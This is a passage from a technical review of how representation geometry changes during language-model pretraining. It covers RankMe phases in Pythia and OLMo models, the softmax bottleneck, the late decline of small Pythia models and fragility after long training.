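Li and colleagues tracked the training of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens. In all of them, the loss falls almost steadily, while RankMe falls, rises, and falls again.

In the first phase, called "warmup" because it coincides with the rise in learning rate, the representations collapse onto a few dominant directions. At step 1,000, the 7B OLMo-2 model produced repetitive text unrelated to its prompt. In the second, "entropy-seeking" phase, RankMe grows two- to threefold as the representations spread into new directions. In the third, "compression-seeking" phase, the variance again becomes more concentrated along the leading directions, so RankMe falls and α rises.

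The pattern holds for different sample sizes, passage lengths and evaluation texts, and in intermediate layers as well as the last one. It has less support across seeds, because Li and colleagues had only one run of each model. Compression is also not always the final phase. The 7B OLMo-2 model shows signs of a further expansion and compression later on. Li and colleagues also report that RankMe rises with longer pretraining in the 1B OLMo-2 model, among the base checkpoints they used for fine-tuning.

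*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) gives more precise step numbers. It reports RankMe computed from the singular values of representations in Pythia-160M, 410M and 2.8B, using passages from the Pile and six sets of prompts that test abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. At all three sizes and on all seven sets, RankMe fell by 50% to 90%, reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, and then partly recovered. The late compression was much smaller, at least for the 2.8B model on the Pile, where RankMe fell 7%, from 520 at step 100,000 to 484 at step 143,000.

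Song and colleagues found the same sequence in Pythia-1.4B, but with a much larger late fall. Their ten checkpoints from step 6,000 onwards have a median of about 79 effective directions, while the last has 27. The two results don't directly conflict, because Billa used a different model and different texts. The formula probably also explains part of the gap, since growth in one direction affects the participation ratio much more than it affects RankMe computed from singular values. A claim that representations "compress" late in training therefore needs to specify both the formula and the model.

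Two further results suggest that this is a change in the overall shape of the representations, and that much of the finer structure is in place before it. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* reports that by step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, tokens in Pythia have largely the same nearest neighbours as in Mamba, while the overall geometry takes far longer to settle. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes a late fall in RankMe in newly trained language models, whose timing and size vary by layer. The model as a whole may therefore have no single turning point, even though a curve for the last layer alone shows one.

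### What the models learn in each phase

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues measured how closely Pythia's predictions follow the statistics of its training text. They used an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training data and counts what came next. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, this stretch was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases, so the ∞-gram model mostly reflects short sequences. Li and colleagues define "distributional memorisation" as the rank correlation between the probabilities that Pythia and the ∞-gram model assign to the target answers. It is high if both assign high probabilities to the same answers, even if Pythia can't reproduce any passage of its training text.

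In the Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation rises during the expansion, peaks near its end, and stays level or falls slightly during the compression. Accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions in SciQ improves in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, rises suddenly at about the time memorisation stops increasing, so most of the gain comes during the compression.

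Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range patterns during the expansion and learn to combine information over longer contexts during the compression. The n-gram result supports the claim about short-range patterns well, and it agrees with the order of learning that Michaelov and colleagues found in their regressions. The claim about longer contexts relies on treating TriviaQA as a test of long context, but TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge.

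The sudden rise on TriviaQA may partly come from the scoring. An answer of several tokens counts only if all of them are acceptable, so accuracy can stay near zero while the probability of the right answer grows. Billa saw accuracy lag in this way in small models trained on arithmetic and other simple tasks. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as long to reach 50% as the log-probability of the correct answer took to pass the midpoint between its initial and final values. Plotting the log-probability of TriviaQA answers in Pythia would show whether the models start to learn these facts during the expansion.

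In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed parts of the representations and tested the models on SciQ, where guessing among the four options gives an accuracy of 0.25:

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
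| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The ten directions with the most variance are almost useless on their own, and removing them hardly hurts performance. The information needed for SciQ must therefore be spread over many weaker directions, which still matter as their share of the variance falls. This rules out the simplest explanation of why performance improves during compression, that the model packs its knowledge into a few dominant directions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion from probes for facts. Pythia has a far more dominant leading direction than Mamba, but removing the leading directions damaged the probes about equally in both. Repeating the SciQ experiment on checkpoints from the expansion phase would show whether useful information moves towards or away from the leading directions as training continues.

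### Evidence below one billion parameters

Li and colleagues study Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, but nearly all of their analysis uses models with at least 1 billion. For smaller models, they plot only RankMe and the decay rate, and report that the three phases are still present. The tests of n-gram memorisation, TriviaQA and the leading directions all use the larger models, so the evidence connecting the phases to behaviour comes only from those.

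Billa's results strengthen the case for an early collapse in small models. The order of the seven sets of texts by RankMe value was the same in Pythia-160M and 410M, and almost the same in 2.8B. For six of the seven sets, the lowest value at 2.8B differed from the lowest at 160M by 4% to 22%. On a separate set of logical deduction problems, Pythia-410M also showed a slow decline after the recovery.

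The collapse also occurs in much smaller models. Billa trained six sizes of transformer, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks that included copying, sorting and multiplication. At every size, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps, and layers near the output collapsed most. In a four-layer model doing modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division), effective rank at the low point was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. The last layer's minimum on this task stayed near 2 across all six sizes. Billa relates this to earlier work showing that models can solve such problems by arranging numbers around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

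The later compression may depend more on size. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) used information theory to measure compression by how much information a representation keeps about its input. In this sense, a good representation keeps only what helps to predict the output. The larger models first gained information about the output and then approached the theoretical optimum, but a model with 1 billion parameters completed only the first stage. Results on compression from models above 1 billion parameters may therefore not carry over to those below. The evidence for RankMe is indirect, though, because a model could keep the same information while concentrating its variance in fewer directions.

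Neither Li and colleagues nor Billa study the 14M, 31M or 70M Pythia models. Seeds reconverge the least at these sizes, so RankMe curves for them would be particularly useful.

### Why rank could rise and then fall

Li and colleagues also looked for a cause in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It multiplies each input by a matrix to get a set of features, then multiplies the features by a second matrix W to get a score for every class. The classes play the role of tokens, and the loss is the same cross-entropy loss that language models use. Let f be the table of features for all the inputs and A the table of errors. Each entry of A is the probability that the model gives a class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. With learning rate η, training changes the features and the weights according to

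df/dt = −η A Wᵀ,

dW/dt = −η fᵀ A.

If the features and weights start out balanced, so that fᵀf = WWᵀ, these equations keep them balanced. The two tables then share the same directions and have singular values of the same size. The singular value σᵢ changes at the rate

|dσᵢ/dt| = η |gᵢ| σᵢ,

where gᵢ measures how much of the remaining error lies along direction i.

Strong directions therefore gain the most in absolute terms, which Li and colleagues call a selection bias. This alone would leave the effective rank unchanged. If every singular value grew by 10%, for example, their shares would stay the same. The effective rank changes only when gᵢ differs between directions. It rises while the weaker directions grow faster in relative terms, and falls once the stronger ones do.

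Suppose two singular values start at 2 and 1, grow to 2.5 and 2, and finish at 6 and 3. RankMe, computed from their squares, rises from 1.65 to 1.95 and then falls back to 1.65. Both singular values grow throughout, so "compression" does not require any direction to shrink.

In the toy model, frequent classes produce most of the error early in training, so the model learns to separate them first. As it does, the feature and weight directions align. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about the frequent classes, and the rank rises. Eventually the rarer classes begin to separate too. Because there are fewer dimensions than classes, no unused directions remain, and the model has to reuse existing ones. The strongest direction now grows fastest, and the rank falls.

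To find out which conditions matter, Li and colleagues changed them in turn:

| Change to the toy model | Effect on rank after the initial phase |
|---|---|
| All classes equally frequent | Keeps growing, with no compression |
| Three dimensions for four classes | Keeps growing, with no compression |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Grows quickly, then levels off |

Three dimensions are enough in the second case because four points can all be equally far apart in three-dimensional space, like the corners of a tetrahedron. With squared error and unequal class frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent classes.

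Language models meet all three conditions for compression. They are trained with cross-entropy loss, some tokens are much more common than others, and the vocabulary is larger than the hidden dimension. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while its hidden dimension is 2,048 in the 1.4B model and 128 in the 14M model. If the toy model's explanation applies to language models, the smallest models should also compress, and the shortage of dimensions should affect them more.

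There are good reasons to be cautious about applying the toy model's explanation to language models. The analysis replaces the loss with a linear approximation and assumes that learning about one input never changes the output for another, an assumption Li and colleagues admit is unrealistic for text. The toy model also has no attention or context. It can explain how rank might rise and then fall, but not why n-gram memorisation should peak during one phase and TriviaQA accuracy rise during the other. The controls show that the conditions are necessary in the toy model, but they are hard to test in a language model because natural text always has common and rare words.

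### The phases side by side

Fehlauer and colleagues mention the resemblance to their four phases of similarity between seeds in a single footnote, where they note only that effective rank also goes through distinct phases. The published figures allow a rough comparison by training step:

| Steps | Predictions in Pythia | Effective rank in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 256 | Models learn word frequencies; seeds converge from about step 16 | Falls by 50% to 90%, with a minimum between steps 32 and 256 |
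| 256 to 2,000 | Models begin to use context; seeds diverge | Recovers, by step 1,000 on logical deduction problems |
| 2,000 to 100,000 | Seeds slowly reconverge in larger models | Starts to fall, at a step that varies with the text |
| 100,000 to 143,000 | Larger models continue to reconverge | Falls by 7% on the Pile at 2.8B |

The first two rows are consistent with each other. A model that predicts from word frequencies alone gives nearly the same output for every text, so its last layer hardly needs to distinguish between texts. Once context affects the predictions, the representations need more directions to tell texts apart. The collapse therefore accompanies the seeds' convergence, and the expansion begins at about the time the seeds diverge.

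The match isn't exact even here. On logical deduction problems, RankMe reaches its minimum at step 32, when the models have barely begun to learn word frequencies, but the seeds are most alike near step 256. Checkpoint spacing cannot explain the gap, because there are checkpoints at steps 64 and 128. The representations may collapse before the predictions catch up, or the minimum may depend on the choice of prompts.

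The comparison becomes much looser after about step 2,000, when the seeds of the larger models start to reconverge. The slow fall in rank starts near step 1,000 on the logical deduction problems, but on the Pile the fall that Billa reports covers only steps 100,000 to 143,000. Li and colleagues' n-gram results cannot supply a common boundary either, because memorisation peaks near the end of the expansion and not at a fixed step. If falling rank caused seeds to reconverge, models whose seeds stay apart should not compress. RankMe curves for the 14M and 31M PolyPythias runs would test this.

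The learning rate also complicates the early comparison, because the collapse, the recovery by step 1,000, the first two phases of seed similarity and most of the third all fall within Pythia's warm-up. The collapse in Billa's own models also fell within their warm-up, which lasted 1,000 steps. Training the same model with a much shorter or longer warm-up would show whether the timing of the collapse depends on the schedule.

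### Whether a fall in rank is good or bad

A fall in effective rank does not always accompany the same change in behaviour. The models improve during the initial collapse, because learning word frequencies lowers the loss considerably, but they also improve during the expansion, when the rank rises.

The evidence on the late fall in rank from models above 1 billion parameters is mostly favourable. SciQ accuracy correlates negatively with RankMe across checkpoints in every model Li and colleagues tested, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. The published p-values imply about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model. These correlations are less informative than they look, because accuracy rises for most of training and would correlate with anything else that moves mainly in one direction. The p-values also treat successive checkpoints of one run as independent observations. A more convincing test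 would remove the overall trend and check whether accuracy gains are larger over intervals when the rank falls faster.

Garrido and colleagues found the opposite relationship in image models. Across 110 models trained with five methods, those with a higher RankMe generally performed better than others trained with the same method. However, they compared finished models trained with different settings, not successive checkpoints of one model. They considered a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warned against using RankMe to compare different methods.

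Billa's results on logical deduction problems give the clearest reason not to treat compression as a sign of progress. In both Pythia-410M and 2.8B, RankMe on these problems collapsed by step 32, recovered by step 1,000 and then slowly declined for the rest of training. The 2.8B model's accuracy rose from 0% at step 10,000 to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end, while the 410M model's accuracy peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. Although this is one task and one run per model, the similar changes in rank are enough to show that RankMe alone cannot distinguish a lasting gain from the loss of an ability.

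A fall in rank can also both help and harm the same model. Li and colleagues found that the RankMe of an 8-billion-parameter model fell steadily during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After this training, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256, probably because its answers had become less varied.

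Billa makes a stronger claim, that changes in RankMe come before new abilities and could help developers anticipate them. In the small models, RankMe reached its minimum before the models learned each hard task, at every size. But Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by when the models learned them, and the hard ones take thousands of steps, so a minimum in the first 1,000 steps was bound to come first. Among the hard tasks, RankMe did not predict which a model would learn first. Pythia-410M went through the same early collapse and recovery but gained no lasting ability at logical deduction.

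Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Billa tried intervening by freezing one layer of a two-layer model during the collapse. Freezing the layer nearer the output delayed learning of three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the other layer brought it forward by 8,000. With a different seed, freezing either layer delayed it.

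## Late decline in small models and its disputed cause

The smallest Pythia models get worse before their training ends. Researchers usually call this late decline "saturation", although performance falls rather than levels off. Since 2024 the leading explanation has been that small models are too narrow for their vocabulary, which eventually makes the unembedding matrix collapse. In a 2026 experiment, a model as narrow as Pythia-14M, trained in nearly the same way, neither collapsed nor declined, which casts doubt on this explanation. The decline in Pythia is well documented, but nobody has established its cause.

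### How much the models lose

Biderman and colleagues had already noticed the decline on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, then measured the loss of Pythia's checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss reached a minimum and rose again late in training. For Pythia-160M, they also compared the best checkpoint with the final one:

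| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze, accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC (Easy), accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the increase on LAMBADA corresponds to a 0.29-nat rise in loss. Comparing the best of many checkpoints with the last one tends to exaggerate a decline, because task scores fluctuate. But all six scores got worse, and van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy fall across ten seeds at every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models.

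Godey and colleagues also asked how good the small models should have been. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens T, to the models from 410M upwards:

L(N, T) = 119.09 / N^0.246 + 410.7 / T^0.28 + 1.69.

For 160 million parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives a predicted loss of about 3.08. The final checkpoints of the smaller models were on average 8% worse than predicted, which would be a gap of about 0.25 at this size. Their best checkpoints were about 4% worse than predicted. Godey and colleagues expected some shortfall at the best checkpoints, because the learning rate was still falling at that point.

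The 410M model is a borderline case. Godey and colleagues report that its loss rises, but van der Wal and colleagues found no drop in its accuracy.

### Why another study sees no rise in the loss

Fehlauer and colleagues contradict this account, writing that the loss of the Pythia models falls monotonically throughout training. They measured runs with newer seeds on a much smaller sample of held-out text, at widely spaced checkpoints ending at step 128,000, whereas Godey and colleagues tested the original runs on text from the training set.

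The choice of seeds probably doesn't explain the conflict, since accuracy falls in the other runs too. The choice of text should have the opposite effect, because a model that has begun to memorise its training data would have a lower loss on it late in training. The smaller sample gives noisier estimates, but much of this noise cancels when every checkpoint processes the same tokens.

Sparse checkpoints are a more likely explanation. After step 32,000, Fehlauer and colleagues have checkpoints only at steps 64,000 and 128,000, and none from the last 15,000 steps. If a model's loss bottomed out at step 90,000 and then rose slightly, it could still be lower at step 128,000 than at step 64,000. A small rise is also hard to see on a curve that starts near 10.8 nats and drops to 3 or 4. In a footnote about groups of tokens, Fehlauer and colleagues describe the loss as "(almost)" monotonically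 decreasing, so their statement is best read as a description of the curve's overall shape.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, also found that Pythia-14M's loss on text from the Pile rises near the end of training, which supports Godey and colleagues, at least for that model. Van der Wal and colleagues have published the training logs of their runs, which could show whether loss rises late in training for each seed.

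### The softmax bottleneck

To predict the next token, Pythia-14M scores about 50,000 candidates using a representation of only 128 numbers. Each token has a row of 128 numbers in the unembedding matrix W. The model multiplies this row by the representation entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

The representations of many contexts form a matrix H with one row per context and d columns. The matrix of all scores is HWᵀ, and its rank can't exceed d. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true matrix of log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, no setting of the parameters can reproduce it. Godey and colleagues credit this argument, known as the softmax bottleneck, to 2018 work by Yang and colleagues.

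A model with one dimension and three tokens shows the problem. Let the unembedding matrix hold −1 for "tea", 0 for "coffee" and 1 for "juice", and let h be the representation of the context:

| h | Scores for tea, coffee, juice | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |

Whatever the value of h, "coffee" never gets more than a third of the probability. Suppose that three contexts each call for a different drink. A suitable table of scores would be

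| | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Context 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Context 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting 2/3 from every entry leaves all the probabilities unchanged and reduces the rank of the table from 3 to 2. So two dimensions are enough, with the three tokens at the corners of a triangle, but one dimension is not.

Modeling real text seems to require far more dimensions than small models have. Godey and colleagues built 5-gram models from three collections of text and arranged the probabilities in a table with one row for each four-token context. They calculated how closely a table of lower rank could match it. The error halved with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions but became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000.

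The bottleneck restricts a model less than this suggests. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a model with two or more dimensions can match the correct probability of the most likely token to any precision, however large the vocabulary. The bottleneck therefore limits how well a narrow model can match the whole distribution, but doesn't in principle prevent it from choosing the right answer.

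Another difficulty is that Pythia-14M's hidden dimension stays at 128 throughout training. This fixed limit could explain why the model stops improving, but explaining why it gets worse requires something that changes during training.

### How little the theorem shows

Godey and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Suppose a model had ideal representations of every context, and let W* be the best unembedding matrix for them, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on in decreasing order. If the matrix may only have rank d, and V is the vocabulary size, then as d approaches V

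extra loss = O(√(σ²_{d+1} + … + σ²_V)).

The O means "at most a constant multiple of". The proof starts from the fact that a small change to the matrix changes the loss by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem then gives the distance from W* to the nearest matrix of rank d, which is the square root above.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the harm a low rank can do, so it doesn't prove that a low rank does any harm. It applies when d is close to V, but in Pythia-14M d is a tiny fraction of V. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose, because the matrix nearest to W* need not have the lowest loss. In their test on Pythia-1B, the loss grew slowly as the approximation got worse, and performance began to suffer only at a relative error of about 0.6. The theorem also doesn't involve training time, so it can't predict a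 late decline.

### Experiments that limit the rank

The experimental evidence is stronger. Godey and colleagues froze everything in trained Pythia models and Llama-7B except the unembedding matrix, then trained a replacement for that matrix on about 150 million tokens from the Pile. The replacement was a product of two thinner matrices, AB, whose shared dimension r caps its rank. Performance began to drop noticeably when r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. That threshold lies between the hidden dimensions of Pythia-160M (768) and Pythia-410M (1,024).

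But the frozen layers had learned to work with a full-rank matrix, and a model trained with the restriction from the start might adapt to it. Godey and Artzi tested this with eight models of about 2 billion parameters. All had the same layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, but their unembedding matrices had ranks from 32 to 4,096. After training on 11 billion tokens, loss was lower at each higher rank. The model with the highest rank needed about 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with the lowest. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still lowered the loss, so the benefit did not stop at a rank of 1,000.

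They explain the difference by what happens to the error signal. During training, the signal passes backwards through the unembedding matrix to reach the layers below. Return to the one-dimensional model at h = 0, and suppose that "coffee" is correct. The errors (each token's probability, minus 1 for the correct one) are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by −1, 0 and 1 and adding up gives

−1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.

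The layers below receive no signal, although the model gives the right answer a probability of only a third. Godey and Artzi found that in real models, including Pythia, the signal loses 95% to 99% of its magnitude at this point.

This loss can keep a model from learning even a trivial pattern. In an artificial language where every sequence repeats a single token, a model with 576 dimensions learned well when there were 1,024 possible tokens. With 131,072, none of the learning rates tested worked well, even though suitable parameter values exist.

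None of this directly explains a late decline. The 2-billion-parameter models processed only about 5.5 tokens per parameter, while Pythia-14M processed about 21,000. The restricted versions of the 2-billion-parameter models learned more slowly, which is different from learning something and then losing it. In the checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the share of the signal lost stayed nearly constant throughout training, so the bottleneck gives no obvious reason for a decline to start late. Godey and Artzi suggest only that the bottleneck might help explain instability once the unembedding matrix approaches collapse.

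Removing the bottleneck from a small model would be a more direct test. Godey and Artzi tried three simple remedies, including a penalty that pushed the matrix towards orthogonal directions, and all of them slowed learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes an output layer with a second route for predictions and error signals. If a 14M Pythia model with this output layer still declined, the bottleneck would be an unlikely cause.

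### The collapse of the unembedding matrix

Godey and colleagues found that the singular values of the unembedding matrix change late in training in Pythia models with fewer than 410M parameters. The values first become more alike until they are nearly equal, then one suddenly becomes much larger than the rest. This reversal happens at roughly the same time as the drop in performance. Larger models do not show this sequence.

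Godey and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence between the normalised singular values and a uniform distribution. For n singular values, it is related to effective rank by

effective rank = n × exp(−KL).

With 768 dimensions, a KL of 0.05 gives an effective rank of 731, and a KL of 1 gives 283. The matrix therefore has an unusually high effective rank just before the collapse, and its rank becomes low only after the model has begun to deteriorate.

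Godey and colleagues measured the anisotropy of the last layer's representations, which is the average cosine similarity between pairs of them and equals 1 if they all point the same way. Anisotropy rose abruptly around the start of the decline, but only in models of up to 160M parameters. The researchers suspect that the new dominant direction in the unembedding matrix reflects how common each token is.

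The collapse doesn't seem to be peculiar to the original runs, since Elgaar and Amiri saw a similar late jump in the small models they retrained. Godey and colleagues report a late rise in loss at 410M parameters, but they don't report either of these changes in the model's geometry. If the rise is real, a model can decline without collapsing.

The two unstable 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, may well have a separate problem from the collapse that Godey and colleagues describe in smaller models. Van der Wal and colleagues liken the two because the singular values change abruptly in both, but the order of the changes differs. In the unstable runs, the spread of the singular values first grows and then shrinks as performance drops, whereas in the smaller models it first shrinks and then grows as performance declines. The unstable runs also have loss spikes, and their singular-value statistics are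 averages over all weight matrices.

### A matched model that does not decline

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from Pythia. Godey and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that all small models decline, and noted that OPT-125M lacks strong anisotropy in its last layer. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained 108 OLMo-style models in six sizes, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding matrices. They varied the batch size, learning rate, amount of text and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

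Across all the models, a higher effective rank of the unembedding matrix went with a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. After controlling for the training settings, the correlation fell to −0.13 in one of the paper's tables and −0.26 in another. Small batches and weak weight decay both lowered the effective rank, yet the 4M and 8M models performed best with weak weight decay. Effective rank therefore seems to reflect how a model was trained more than how good it is.

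For the late decline, the most important test is a separate OLMo-14M model that copies the configuration of Pythia-14M. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the only architectural difference is in how each layer combines its attention heads with its MLP. Pythia uses parallel attention, in which both parts read the same input x and the layer adds their outputs:

output = x + attention(x) + MLP(x).

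OLMo-14M uses sequential attention, in which the MLP reads the result of the attention step:

y = x + attention(x), output = y + MLP(y).

Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. OLMo-14M showed neither change.

Both models have the same width and an equally tight softmax bottleneck, so neither narrowness nor the bottleneck is enough to cause the decline. The comparison doesn't include a wider model, so it can't rule out that the bottleneck limits the performance of both.

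Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a version of OLMo-14M on 8 billion tokens with batches of 32 sequences. Its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss did not rise. So a low rank doesn't by itself make a model decline, at least over a run of this length. The run took about 122,000 steps, close to Pythia's 143,000, but Pythia-14M processes 8 billion tokens by about step 3,800. If the harm depends on the amount of text, the run ended too early to show it.

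They conclude that a low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for the decline. There is some evidence that it is not sufficient, but they have not shown that it is unnecessary. That would require a model that declines while its effective rank stays high. Pythia-410M is the only candidate, and its decline is disputed.

The two 14M models may also be less closely matched than they look. Kulkarni and colleagues trained theirs on the raw Pile. If they compared it with the original Pythia-14M run, which used deduplicated text, the models also differ in their training data. This probably doesn't explain why only one declines, because van der Wal and colleagues saw the decline across seeds, and the other nine seeds were trained on the standard Pile.

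Results from other small models support the view that decline isn't inevitable. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens of web text. The perplexity of their 30M model kept improving with more training text.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
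| Pythia-14M | 300 billion | about 21,000 | Yes |
| Pythia-160M | 300 billion | about 1,900 | Yes |
| OLMo-14M, matched to Pythia-14M | Same as Pythia-14M | about 21,000 | No |
| OLMo-14M, low effective rank | 8 billion | about 570 | No |
| 30M model of Springer and colleagues | 128 billion | about 4,300 | No |

The 30M model processed more than twice as much text per parameter as Pythia-160M without declining. The comparison is imperfect because Springer and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text and lowered the learning rate to zero each time, whereas Pythia's learning rate stops at a tenth of its peak.

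### Remaining candidates

Parallel attention is the obvious candidate for the cause, because it is the only architectural difference that Kulkarni and colleagues name between the two 14M models. They note earlier evidence that it can perform worse than sequential attention. But the larger Pythia models also use it and don't decline, so it could only be harmful in combination with something else, such as a small width. The two 14M models were also trained with different software, which may differ in details that the configuration files don't list. Retraining Pythia-14M with sequential attention in EleutherAI's own software would isolate the effect of parallel attention and take little compute.

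The second candidate is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues found that it was much higher in Pythia-14M than in their 14M models, and suggested that capping it might help. But a large spectral norm may just be another measure of the collapse. If a matrix has 128 singular values of 1 and one of them grows to 50, its effective rank drops from 128 to 59, even though the other 127 values haven't changed. Capping the norm throughout training would show whether it causes the decline. If the cap prevented the collapse but the model still declined, something else would have to be the cause.

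The speed of the collapse may also matter. Effective rank fell abruptly in Pythia-14M but gradually in the low-rank OLMo-14M. The layers below the unembedding matrix learn to produce representations that suit it, and they might adapt to a slow change but not to a sudden one. This could explain why the same loss of rank harms one model and not the other, but not what triggers the sudden change. Forcing an abrupt collapse in a healthy model and a slow one in a copy would separate the effect of speed from that of rank.

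Numerical precision is the proposed cause with the least evidence. EleutherAI trained the small Pythia models partly in float16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. It can't represent values above 65,504, and between 64 and 128 its values are 1/16 apart, so tokens with nearly equal scores can be rounded to the same score. A growing spectral norm could make such errors worse by producing larger scores. However, no published experiment on late decline seems to have varied the precision, and larger Pythia models also trained in 16 bits without declining.

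A high learning rate alone seems unlikely to cause the late decline, although the Pythia models that decline most clearly also have the highest rates. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their smallest models with a peak rate of 0.015, fifteen times that of Pythia-14M, and report stable performance even after very long training.

On present evidence, the most plausible cause is a combination of narrowness with Pythia's design and training set-up. Narrowness didn't harm OLMo-14M, and parallel attention and 16-bit training didn't harm the larger Pythia models. No study seems to have changed these factors one at a time in Pythia.

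### Fragility after long pretraining

Long training can also cause a different problem, which Springer and colleagues call "catastrophic overtraining". The model keeps improving, but fine-tuning damages it more easily. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier OLMo model, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, by up to 3 percentage points on a test of instruction following and about 2 on ARC science questions. They found no such effect in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

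In Pythia's late decline, by contrast, the unmodified checkpoints get worse. An evaluation of fine-tuned models alone could confuse the two.

Springer and colleagues reproduced the fragility in their small models by adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more text. For example, if a model's loss is 3.60, 3.50 and 3.45 after three increasingly long runs, and the noise adds 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the loss with noise is 3.65, 3.60 and 3.65. It falls while the model improves faster than the damage grows, and then rises, even though the loss without noise keeps falling.

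They also derived this pattern in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the ordinary loss by σ². But it also gives the noise another direction in which to do harm, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The net change in the loss with noise is

(2dγ² − σ) σ.

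With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the loss under weight noise by 3, but learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. Weak features, which the network learns last, therefore increase the loss when the weights are perturbed.

Later work relates the fragility to the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that in public checkpoints, noise in the weights shifts a model's predictions more, as measured by KL divergence, as the learning rate decays. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a training method that favours parameter values whose nearby values also have a low loss. This delayed the onset of catastrophic overtraining in 60M OLMo models. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also reduced how much models forgot for a given amount of new learning.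 The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more text were still more fragile.

Effective rank predicts this fragility poorly. After Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned their models on computer code, the loss on the Pile was similar whatever the original rank, and the models with the most collapsed unembedding matrices often did best. However, rounding the weights to fewer bits badly degraded the 4M models with very low rank, which had performed well until then.

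Some apparent fragility comes from how researchers test for it. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) replaced the token embeddings of OLMo 2 checkpoints and trained new ones with the other layers frozen. Later checkpoints relearned more slowly, which looked like a loss of learning ability. But OLMo 2 applies weight decay to nearly everything except the input embeddings, so the embeddings keep growing. In the 1-billion-parameter model, their typical size rose from 0.068 at step 40,000 to 0.153 at step 300,000, so the same learning rate was less than half as large relative to the embeddings. The frozen layers had also adapted to the statistics of the old embeddings. After Nakatsuka and Kubo corrected for both effects, the later checkpoints did better than the early one by 0.08 to 0.12 nats.

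## Whether the phases are distinct and coincide across measures

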